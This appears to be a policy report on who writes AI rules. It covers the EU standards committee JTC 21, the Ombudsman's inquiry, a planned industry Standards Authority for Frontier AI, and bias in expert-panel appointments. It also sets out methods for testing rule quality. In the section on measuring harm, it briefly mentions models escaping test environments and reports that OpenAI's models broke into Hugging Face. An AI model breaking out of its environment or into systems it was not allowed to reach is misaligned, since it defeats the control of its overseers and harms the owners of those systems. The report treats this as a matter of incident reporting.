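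The European Commission has no vote in the committee. It told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials attend as observers and do not draft. But a standard is worth much less to a company if the Commission refuses to cite it, so the drafters have good reason to listen. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, as a substitute, because it uses a different concept of risk from the Act's.

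### A remit without frontier models

The Commission set the committee's remit in a request of May 2023, which it amended in 2025. The European Files lists the request's ten subjects: risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. They all concern high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, and the standards have to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The remit leaves little room for concerns about losing control of a frontier model. Discrimination is central to the committee's work, although the Code's chairs had taken it off their mandatory list.

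It would be hard to add frontier models to the request now. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found "significant ambiguity" about what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it. (Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the Code.)

Even the existing subjects involve choices that engineers have no special authority to make, such as how much bias is acceptable in a system that ranks job applicants. When the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry into the standards, she pointed out in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) that the drafters have to make discretionary choices about fundamental rights. The consumer organisation BEUC had already asked, in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), for a check that new EU laws do not delegate lawmaking to standards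 bodies.

### Who writes the drafts

Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of the membership. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. It put these figures to the European Commission (2025), which replied in January 2025 that inclusiveness was a priority. A year later the Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

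Both figures could be roughly right. A freelance consultant might count as "independent" in the questionnaire and as a consultancy in the campaigners' list, and the questionnaire covers only the people who answered it. The Commission cannot check the figures, because the committee's online platform shows it which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and affiliation. The Code's organisers also withheld their list of participants, but published the names and posts of the 13 people who drafted it.

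The Commission defends industry's "central" role by arguing that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejects using its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules here, because they would shut out anyone who works for an AI provider. That is a fair argument against a ban, but it doesn't explain why a member's employer should be confidential.

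### The delays and the fast track

The committee was due to finish in April 2025. The Commission extended the deadline to August 2025, but the committee missed that too. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC moved the target to the last quarter of 2026 and adopted what they called exceptional measures to meet it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two of them. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see these drafts for "information and final comments". Second, if the public enquiry on a draft was positive, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version.

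Leaders of several of the standards projects protested that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied, correctly, that each draft would still go to a public enquiry. But commenters gain little from an enquiry if their comments are answered only in the next edition.

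The fast track made the committee's drafting more like the Code's, with a small group writing and everyone else commenting. But the Code's chairs had to be free of conflicting financial interests, and the committee that the small group came from had no such rule.

The results so far are modest. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, did go to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives its entry into force as 14 October. The cybersecurity standard reached the enquiry stage only in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists it for publication in January 2027, after the new target date.

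### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public could not find out who was writing the standards or read the minutes. The EU's Court of Justice had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) and found an overriding public interest in access to them in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). The group argued from these judgments that the drafting should be open as well.

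The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the judgments do not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In her April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

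The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she credited the Commission with a meaningful review of the standards and with working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how. Her decision doesn't oblige CEN or CENELEC to publish the affiliations or minutes the campaigners had asked for.

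### The three companies' plan

The American plan began with a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. His model was FINRA, the organisation through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises it, the AI industry would fund a federally overseen standards body whose pre-release reviews of models would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of market access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead wanted a federal agency with the power from the outset to block a model's release, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted an American-led international forum to certify companies and countries.

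By 24 September the federal oversight was gone. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were proceeding on their own and hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. The fullest retelling of that report, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body but stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

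SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' voluntary commitments into specific practices and decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some of the group thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough.

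Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that membership was also undecided and that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. The comparison with FINRA is therefore rather generous to SAFA, since FINRA can fine and expel brokers and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. No launch or appointment had become public by early December.

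### The outside experts under discussion

The working group reportedly discussed several candidates for chief executive, chair and similar posts: Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had approached Krishnan about the top job, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The group also reportedly discussed Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. Some candidates had not yet heard from the companies, and others may no longer be under consideration.

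None of these accounts explains why any candidate was named, so there is no evidence that views on catastrophic risk counted for or against anyone. Christiano's public warnings about loss of control evidently did not rule him out. His expertise would explain the interest in him as well as his views would, since he advises CAISI, and Barnes's organisation already tests frontier models. The executive candidates are mostly known for politics and business, which suggests the founders wanted people who could deal with Washington.

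Both possible advisers would also have conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and METR might seek certification as an auditor from the body Barnes would advise. An adviser may have little influence over what SAFA finally requires. The reports do not say whether the scientists would write standards, approve them or only comment.

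### The case for company-led rules

Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be "substantial" and come mostly from industry, to attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes this passage and reports that OpenAI confirmed the plan.

OpenAI makes the argument from knowledge in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. It says standards must rest on credible evaluation practice, and it wants to turn lessons from frontier development into practices that governments and independent assessors can use. It points to tests by CAISI and its British counterpart that led to improvements in OpenAI's systems. The company is pursuing the committee route as well as its own. It belongs to the international committee on AI standards and helped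 found the Appia Foundation, which will turn such standards into criteria for assessors.

The founders can also expect quick uptake, at least among themselves, because they would have helped to write the rules. They could start without waiting for a divided administration or for Congress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in response to Hassabis's proposal that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. But Meta was not expected to take part in the first round of assessments, so Clark may have overstated the agreement.

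### The case against

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that AI companies have the deepest technical knowledge but says that those who may benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that the top three developers have all retreated from safety promises or found ways round them within two years, with no outside rule to stop them. A shared standard might make it harder for one company to retreat alone, but it would not stop all three from lowering the standard together.

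ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead proposes a regulator that draws on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, and never lets standards fall below a level already set. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly argued that voluntary certification could help, but would probably not be enough unless a public authority could punish violations or license models.

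Aidan Gomez, who runs the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects to who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, not to guardrails themselves. According to Axios, the big three already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with one.

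The charge is a little weaker because Cohere has an obvious interest of its own and the first assessments would fall mainly on the founders. But SAFA would set the threshold at which other companies' models need assessment, and those companies may have had no part in choosing it. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors about what they sell and when. Government supervision would probably have given the founders some protection, but they lost that prospect when the executive order stalled.

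### Compared with researcher-led drafting

| | JTC 21 | SAFA, as planned | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Request in May 2023, quality-management standard in July 2026 | Proposed in July 2026, launch due by early 2027, no standards yet | Chairs appointed in September 2024, final text in July 2025 |
| Access to company knowledge | Company staff help write the drafts | Founders have their own models and test results | Workshops and written comments |
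| Openness about drafters | Affiliations confidential | Membership undecided | Chairs' names and posts published |
| Openness of drafts | Public at the enquiry stage | No rule announced | Three public drafts |
| Approval from outside | National bodies vote, then the Commission reviews | No government approval | Commission and member states |

Researcher-led drafting looks much faster than drafting by committee, but the two groups had different jobs. JTC 21 had to cover ten subjects and find consensus among people from more than 20 countries, while the Code's chairs could overrule any comment. The chairs also worked faster partly because they modelled some of their text on safety frameworks the companies had already written.

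Company staff probably know the most about how frontier models behave before release. This knowledge helps the public only if they share it even when that is inconvenient for their employer, and neither JTC 21's confidentiality rules nor SAFA's plans as reported would let outsiders check whether they do. The Code's chairs relied on the same companies for information, but they published three drafts that others could check for gaps. After the third draft, the public could see as little of the chairs' work as it can of a standard before the enquiry.

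## Do researchers' public views on risk affect who is appointed and what they may consider?

Nothing on the public record shows an appointing body choosing or rejecting a researcher for an opinion on catastrophic risk. The remits explain more of the pattern, because a group that has to judge frontier models needs specialists, and worry about those models drew many specialists into the field. But appointing bodies rarely publish the papers that would reveal a preference. Public views could matter in at least five ways:

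- The appointing body chooses people because of their views.
- It tries to balance people with opposing views.
- People with strong views apply more often than others.
- The remit calls for a specialism in which strong views are common.
- Members' views shape the text after their appointment.

### The cases side by side

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the 2023 sentence on extinction, give a rough common measure of who has taken a public position. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisation verified signatories by email or personal contact, so a name on the list is reliable. A missing name is much weaker evidence, because some people may not have heard of the statement in time and the web page shows only several hundred signatories before a "Show More" button. The counts below are therefore minimums, and they leave out convinced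 sceptics, who had no reason to sign.

| Group | Appointing body | Remit | Job | Known signatories | Role of the chair | Catastrophic risk in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2018 | European Commission | AI ethics, policy and investment | Advise and write voluntary guidelines | 1 of 52, who signed five years later | Led a group that worked by consensus | A footnote |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | Duties for general-purpose models | Write the Code | 1 of 13 | Chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text | Most of the mandatory list |
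| California working group | Governor Newsom | Frontier models and their risks | Advise | 2 of 23, one of them a co-lead | Three co-leads directed the report | A reason for disclosure and outside checks |
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | General-purpose models, especially systemic risk | Advise and issue alerts | 5 of 60, including the chair and vice-chair | Members recommend, Commission appoints | An early subject of discussion, no known alert |
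| UN Scientific Panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | All non-military AI | Assess evidence | 1 of 40 | Members elect two co-chairs | A small part of the report, then a separate brief |
| JTC 21 | National standards bodies | High-risk AI systems | Write standards | Unknown | Working groups seek consensus | Hardly any room for it |
| SAFA, as planned | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Frontier models | Set standards and certify auditors | Heads of all three laboratories, no appointees yet | Undecided | None yet |

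Known signatories make up 8 or 9% of the three groups whose remit centred on frontier or general-purpose models, and 2 or 3% of the 2018 group and the UN panel, whose remits were broader. We would expect this difference if the remit mattered, but the counts are so small that one more known signatory on the Code's panel would double its share.

The three groups with similar shares also produced very different texts, which their jobs explain better than their members' signatures do.

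### Choosing people for their views, or balancing them

California's appointments are the most suggestive evidence. Li had opposed SB 1047, which looked like a reason for Newsom to choose her. But Cuéllar, another of the three co-leads, had signed the extinction statement, as had Dawn Song, one of the senior advisers. This mixture fits an attempt at balance somewhat better than an attempt to assemble a panel of sceptics, though Newsom never described it that way and may not have known who had signed.

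The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 looks more one-sided. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, signed the statement, as did Bengio, Paul Christiano and David Krueger, who all worked with it. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, a campaigning investigation, traces grants and personal ties between some of them and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much research on AI catastrophe. The investigation does not show why the government picked these people, and the department responsible did not reply to the journalists. Because the taskforce existed to study frontier AI, a search for specialists could have produced the same names.

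Research on other advisory groups gives better evidence that the people who appoint experts care about their views. For *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021) interviewed 15 civil servants and 11 academics about Norway's temporary advisory commissions, then analysed 413 commissions. Interviewees described politicians who narrowed the terms of reference and looked for qualified experts likely to give acceptable advice. None of the civil servants could recall a minister interfering once a commission had started work. Politicians apparently thought open interference would undermine the credibility they wanted from the experts.

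Hesstvedt and Christensen also counted academics who had sat on several commissions, but only under left governments or only under centre-right ones. They made up 0.57 of the 2.55 academics on an average commission, or more than a fifth. Some of this is chance, because if each bloc governs half the time, an academic with two randomly timed appointments has an even chance of getting both from the same side. The figure is therefore an upper limit on this kind of favouritism.

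*Party Representation on Government Advisory Commissions* (Forum and Hesstvedt, 2025), a later draft paper with a stronger design, matched the members of 1,639 Norwegian commissions with lists of election candidates. About a quarter of the members had a party affiliation, although governments had appointed only 5% of them as politicians. When a party entered government, its chance of having at least one member on a given commission rose by 6.8 percentage points. The advantage was largest just after a cabinet formed and had faded after about two and a half years.

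The same data also show balancing between parties. A party whose share of seats in parliament grew by ten percentage points became almost four points more likely to have someone on a commission, whether or not it governed. A mixed panel therefore doesn't rule out favouritism. Party membership is different from a view on AI, but Norway has one of the least politicised civil services in the world, so the result makes it hard to assume that published criteria about expertise settle every appointment.

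Norwegian governments sometimes say they want a balance of opinion. In 2003, the government wanted broad party representation on a commission on regional policy, and all seven parties in parliament got a member. None of the AI bodies with published criteria asked for anything similar. A panel can meet every quota for nationality, gender and interests even if all its members agree about the risk of catastrophe.

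### Who applies, and for which specialism

Strongly motivated people can skew a panel's membership by applying in large numbers, but only if there is an open call. The 2018 group, the Code and both scientific panels all had one.

The Code's terms probably encouraged this kind of self-selection, because months of unpaid work appeal more to people who think the subject is urgent, though also to those who want influence or a line on their CV. The UN panel is the best evidence against self-selection as a full explanation. It drew more candidates than any other group here, yet very few of its members specialise in AI safety. Either worried researchers did not apply in large numbers, or the selection process reduced their share. Nobody outside the UN can tell which without seeing the applications.

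The evidence that the remit affects who is appointed is stronger, because it rests on two comparisons. For the Code, the AI Office filled every seat through the same call at the same time, yet the people with a background in AI safety or frontier models were concentrated in the systemic-risk groups. If the Office had generally preferred researchers who were worried about risk, it would probably have appointed more of them to the group on transparency and copyright too. The second comparison, between the EU and UN scientific panels, is weaker. The EU panel has a far larger share of specialists in catastrophic risk than the UN panel, whose remit is much broader, but the two also had different appointing bodies, quotas and independence rules.

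A researcher's specialism is a poor guide to their opinion on risk. Of the 14 EU panel members known to specialise in frontier or catastrophic risk, four are known signatories: Bengio, Brundage, Moës and Ó hÉigeartaigh. Among 14 colleagues who work on machine learning, security, law or ethics, there is one, José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI. Signatories are more common among the risk specialists, as expected, but most of those specialists are not on the list. In the Code's systemic-risk groups, Bengio is the only known signatory. At least by this measure, critics who treat "works on AI safety" as meaning "expects a catastrophe" would misclassify many people.

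Grinden found something similar in a 2019 study of four Norwegian commissions on the police. From interviews with 18 members and officials, he concluded that the choice of individuals could be fairly random, but the mix of competencies was not. If AI panels work this way, why the Commission wanted safety researchers may matter more than why it chose one over another.

Officials who draft a remit know roughly which people it will attract. One Norwegian ministry official told Hesstvedt and Christensen that the finance ministry's approach was "the questions you ask determine the answers you get". An appointing body that wanted worried researchers could therefore advertise for expertise in loss of control without asking anyone's opinion. The Commission advertised for that expertise in 2025. It also had an ordinary reason to do so, because the AI Act made it responsible for supervising the models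 for which loss of control is a concern.

### What members can do once appointed

The clearest evidence that members' views affect the text comes from the 2018 group, whose passage on long-term dangers shrank while its remit stayed the same. The UN panel's report cites several members' own research. The chairs' outlook may explain the Code's list of mandatory risks, but so may lobbying and the wording of the law. California is a partial exception, because Li opposed SB 1047 but her group still took catastrophic risk seriously.

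In Norway, the secretariat usually drafts much of a commission's report, and on average about half of the secretariat's staff (1.72 of 3.5) came from the ministry that had appointed the commission. One researcher told Hesstvedt and Christensen that between meetings the secretariat had deleted passages the members had agreed on and added new ones. Officials could defend such changes as technical advice, which made the changes harder to challenge than an order from a minister. Hesstvedt and Christensen did not test whether the ministry staffing or the edits changed the final recommendations.

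AI groups have similar arrangements. The AI Office gave the Code's chairs a first proposal for the list of risks, and consultants summarised comments for them. At the UN, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies was one of three bodies that reviewed candidates for the scientific panel, according to Guterres in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Tucker and colleagues point out that this office also houses the panel's secretariat and has a policy mandate of its own. This does not prove that the office steers the panel, but explaining the panel's emphasis only by its members' opinions ignores the staff who helped to sift the candidates and now support the panel's work.

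A remit can also limit what outspoken members write. Bengio offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because he takes the same public position on every body he serves on. As a chair of the Code, he could help make companies test for loss of control. As co-chair of the UN panel, he may describe that danger but may not recommend licensing frontier AI, which he supports. On the EU panel, he has one of 60 votes on whether to send a warning about a particular model.

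Remits limit how expert groups may present a warning more consistently than they limit which risks the groups may warn about. The UN panel's members, for example, were free to choose loss of control as the topic of their first brief. JTC 21 is an exception because its remit excludes frontier models.

Politicians understand how much depends on a commission's mandate. During budget talks in 2025, Norway's Green Party nearly brought down the government over the mandate of a commission on the country's economic future. Forum and Hesstvedt report that the dispute was about whether the commission should examine oil investment and climate change, and how the mandate should word this. The party supported the budget only after the government promised to change the mandate.

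### A test for biased selection

Suppose that six of 13 appointees had signed a public warning about AI. Is that more than we would expect if the appointing body had paid no attention to signatures? The binomial formula gives an answer:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

Here n is the number of appointees (13), k is the number of signatories among them (6), and p is the share of the qualified pool that signed. C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. If 20% of the pool signed, the chance of exactly six signatories is 1,716 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁷, or 2.3%. Adding the chances of seven through 13 gives a 3.0% chance of at least six.

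These figures are illustrative. The number 13 matches the Code's chairs and vice-chairs, but the six signatures and the pool shares are invented.

| Share of the pool that signed | Chance of 6 or more signatories among 13 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 71% |

Researchers often treat a chance below 5% as evidence that something other than luck was at work. On that convention the same panel looks suspicious if 20% of the pool signed and perfectly ordinary if 40% did. (The 3% is the chance of such a panel under neutral selection, which is not the same as a 3% chance that the selection was neutral.)

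The result depends on who belongs in the pool, which could defensibly be all AI researchers, everyone qualified for the job, or everyone who applied. Suppose 20% of qualified people signed, but signatories were about 2.7 times as likely to apply as the rest. They would then make up 40% of the applicants. A critic who used the qualified population would get 3% and suspect the appointing body of bias, even though it had treated all applicants alike.

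The pool of candidates may also differ from seat to seat. The Code had nine seats for specialists in systemic risk and four for specialists in copyright and documentation. If half of all specialists in the first field had signed, but only one in 20 in the second, the chance of six or more signatories on the panel would be about 30%. A search by specialism alone could therefore easily produce such a panel.

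Bias can also go undetected in a small panel. If 20% of applicants had signed and the appointing body gave each of them double the chance of anyone else, six or more of the 13 appointees would be signatories only 24% of the time, so the test would usually miss the bias. The probability is also 24% if signatories are twice as likely to apply and the selection is neutral, so nobody can distinguish favouritism from self-selection by counting appointees.

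The formula also assumes that each appointment is independent of the others, but appointing bodies fill quotas and look for people who can work together, and colleagues encourage one another to apply. ELLIS, for instance, has ten members on the EU panel. Clusters like this make extreme results more common than the formula implies. The test is also invalid if the critic looks at the appointees first and then searches for a statement that many of them signed.

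Only one of the Code's 13 is a known signatory, and that count needs little explanation. Even if only 5% of the pool had signed, a random draw of 13 would include at least one signatory about half the time. If 40% had signed, a random draw would include one or none only about 1% of the time, and we might wonder whether the AI Office had avoided signatories. Nobody has published the share of the pool that signed, which we would need to decide between these readings.

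### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Applicant lists would be the most useful, because they would supply the missing record of who applied. They would show whether signatories applied more often than other specialists, and whether they succeeded more often. Unsuccessful candidates have a fair claim to privacy, so an outside auditor could match the applications against public statements and release only four numbers: how many signatories applied, how many of them were appointed, and the same two figures for everyone else.

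The EU Scientific Panel may allow an even better comparison, between appointees and people on the reserve list. The European Commission's call (2025) provided for this list, which would hold people the Commission thought suitable but did not appoint. If appointees had signed warnings much more often than equally qualified people on the list, self-selection could not explain the difference, since both groups had applied.

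Scoring sheets would show at which stage of selection a difference arose. At the UN, the three reviewing bodies presumably kept some record of their ratings. If signatories reached the final 40 because they scored well on a specialism the call had asked for, the remit explains their success. If they overtook people with better scores, someone applied another criterion, which might have been nationality rather than views on risk. The scores can also reflect a reviewer's own views on risk, because a reviewer can give an "alarmist" or a "sceptic" a low mark for judgement.

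Officials' correspondence is the most likely place to find evidence of a deliberate choice. Such evidence could include a message recommending someone whose views on risk are unlikely to cause trouble, a list of preferred names that predates the call for candidates, or early drafts of the remit showing that a subject was added or removed. The correspondence could also clear an appointing body of bias, for example by showing that it invited a sceptic who declined. Officials who know that outsiders can request their emails may discuss sensitive matters by telephone instead.

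Interviews can recover some of what was never written down. In the Norwegian studies, civil servants described how ministers chose experts, which no official guideline would have revealed. But people tend to remember their own motives as better than they were, and members often do not know why they were picked. A study of the AI groups would need to include rejected candidates, qualified people who never applied and the staff who drew up the shortlists.

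Forum and Hesstvedt had no list of rejected candidates, so they compared the same party in and out of office. An equivalent study of AI would follow the same researchers across changes of government or commissioner to see whether signatories gain or lose seats. The method needs many appointments, however. Norway has had more than 1,600 commissions since the early 1970s, while AI has had a handful of groups, with some of the same people on several of them. Hesstvedt and Christensen warn that repeat appointments let an appointing body reward agreeable experts and drop awkward ones. But of the four people who went from drafting the Code to the EU Scientific Panel, only Bengio is a known signatory.

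The next good opportunity will come when the current terms end, in mid-2028 for the EU panel and February 2029 for the UN panel, according to dates from IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations. If, before the next calls open, both bodies decide which counts they will publish, nobody will be able to choose the measure after seeing the names.

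## How to test whether expert drafting produces better rules

Researchers can test a rule written by an expert group by checking it against its statute, comparing it with what companies already do and counting who follows it. Even a complete record of who applied to the group and who got in would not show whether the rule is good. The evidence about the EU Code of Practice is mixed. Most of the leading AI companies signed it, but the Commission has had to explain part of it at length, and a member of the European Parliament complained that it excuses companies from a duty in the AI Act. Nobody can yet tell whether officials or companies would have written a better code, because neither group has written one to compare it with.

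### Five measures of rule quality

A rule can be good in at least five ways, and improving it in one way may make it worse in another.

| Quality | Question | Observable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the rule match the statute? | Number of statutory duties it omits or weakens, and of requirements with no basis in the statute |
| Clarity | Do readers understand it in the same way? | Share of compliance officers who give the same answer to a test case |
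| Feasibility | Can companies do what it requires? | Share of requirements that at least one company already meets |
| Proportionality | Is the burden justified by the risk? | Cost per company, compared with the risk its models pose and with the cost of milder measures |
| Effect on harm | Does it prevent damage? | Incidents and near misses, compared with those at similar companies without the rule |

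Fidelity can be hard to check because lawyers can disagree about what counts as an addition. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act contains fairly little on malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the Code requires extensive precautions against it. Those precautions could be new duties or permissible detail, which is the question Ebers raised about outside assessment.

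The Code's drafters evidently left a good deal unclear in one of its twelve commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, although other commitments may be clearer. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out to interpret that commitment alone. It concentrates on the measure that divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, because that measure most needed clarification, and it ends with a checklist for companies.

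A rule's effect on harm matters most and is the hardest to measure. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a good rule halves that chance. The probability of having no catastrophe in ten years is about 90% without the rule (0.99¹⁰) and 95% with it (0.995¹⁰), so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the rule worked.

Researchers have to count more frequent events instead, such as models escaping from a test environment, or measure how long a regulator takes to learn of an incident. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. If so, the regulator's first warning did not come through the Code's provisions on incident reporting. Those provisions may not have covered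 the case, the reporting deadline may not yet have passed, or the company may not have complied. As with California's planned summaries, incident counts depend on how much companies report.

### Coding the changes between drafts

To find out whether a text became stricter, a researcher can list every change between two drafts and have two readers independently classify each one as stronger or weaker, following written instructions. Ideally the readers do not know which draft came later, so that their beliefs about lobbying cannot influence them.

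Suppose they classify 20 changes and agree on 16, or 80%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each reader calls half the changes stronger, they would agree on about 50% even by guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The readers achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance, which many researchers would accept as moderate or fairly good. But with only 20 changes the estimate is rough, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.95.

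Kappa also depends on how unevenly the readers' ratings are split. If each reader had called 16 of the 20 changes weaker, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same 16 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.38.

A high kappa means that two people applied the instructions in the same way, but they could still share a mistake, especially if they trained together. Kappa doesn't measure how important each change was, so 15 small improvements could outnumber the deletion of the one duty that mattered. It also doesn't show why the drafters made a change, and a stronger rule is not necessarily better.

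*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) compares successive drafts of the AI Act. It finds that negotiators weakened the environmental provisions in the position Parliament had adopted in June 2023, particularly those on risk assessment and on the energy models use once they are in service. The paper is a legal analysis rather than a count by independent coders, but it identifies which provisions were weakened and at what stage.

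Careful readers would disagree about whether some changes to the Code made it weaker or stronger. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained no key performance indicators and instead sharpened the commitments on reporting. A coder could call this weaker, because companies lost a measurable target, or stronger, because they had to tell the regulator more. The instructions need to specify how to code such changes before anyone starts.

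### Tracing wording to submissions

Researchers can also look for the origin of a provision by searching the comments on a draft for phrases that were added in the next version. They then check that the comment came first, that the phrase does not come from the statute or an older standard, and that the drafters did not ignore most of the commenter's other requests. The best-documented case is the joint paper in which model providers asked the Code's chairs to stop requiring assessments of discrimination.

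Commenters have an interest in overstating their influence. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, researchers and campaigners, commented on several drafts of the Code and says the final version reflects most of its recommendations. It may be right, but other participants could have made the same recommendations, or the chairs could have planned them already. A researcher would need all the written comments to tell these possibilities apart, and the AI Office has not published them. Tracing comments into the final text also shows more about who influenced a rule than about how good the rule is, because a company may well propose the clearest wording.

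### Asking experts which measures reduce risk

In a structured survey, experts receive the same list of measures and estimate how much each measure would reduce a specified harm. The organisers can then circulate the anonymous answers, with the reasons for them, and ask the experts to estimate again. This gives quieter experts more influence than a meeting would, and it shows where the group disagrees.

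In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that companies might adopt, such as risk assessment before release and outside audits. On average, the experts agreed with all 50. This is evidence that few specialists consider the practices foolish, but it doesn't help a drafter with room for only ten decide which to include. A better survey would make respondents choose a fixed number of practices.

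The larger weakness is that the respondents may belong to the same small field as the drafters. If safety researchers write a code and other safety researchers rate it highly, the rating mostly shows that they share a view. A survey about the Code should therefore also include security engineers, discrimination lawyers and people who have enforced rules in other industries, and report each group's results separately.

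### Comparing requirements with company practice

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides much of what a feasibility test needs. The researchers, working at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

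They then combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling" of 54%. A company that copied all its competitors' best commitments could triple the median score. The ceiling was 75% for governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk.

The comparison suggests where the Code requires the most change. Companies must decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They must also look for risks beyond the mandatory four, yet none scored above 10% on finding new kinds of risk. A regulator who judged feasibility only by existing practice would count these two requirements against the Code, although they may be its most valuable.

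The scores cover only written promises, so a company with careful staff and a brief framework may score below one that promises a lot but does little. The researchers also had to judge how fully each promise met a criterion, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. They reduced the problem by publishing the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores.

### Comparing laws made by different routes

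American states' laws on frontier AI allow a rough comparison between laws passed with and without a commissioned expert report. California's SB 53 followed such a report, but New York and Illinois are not known to have commissioned anything similar before passing their own laws.

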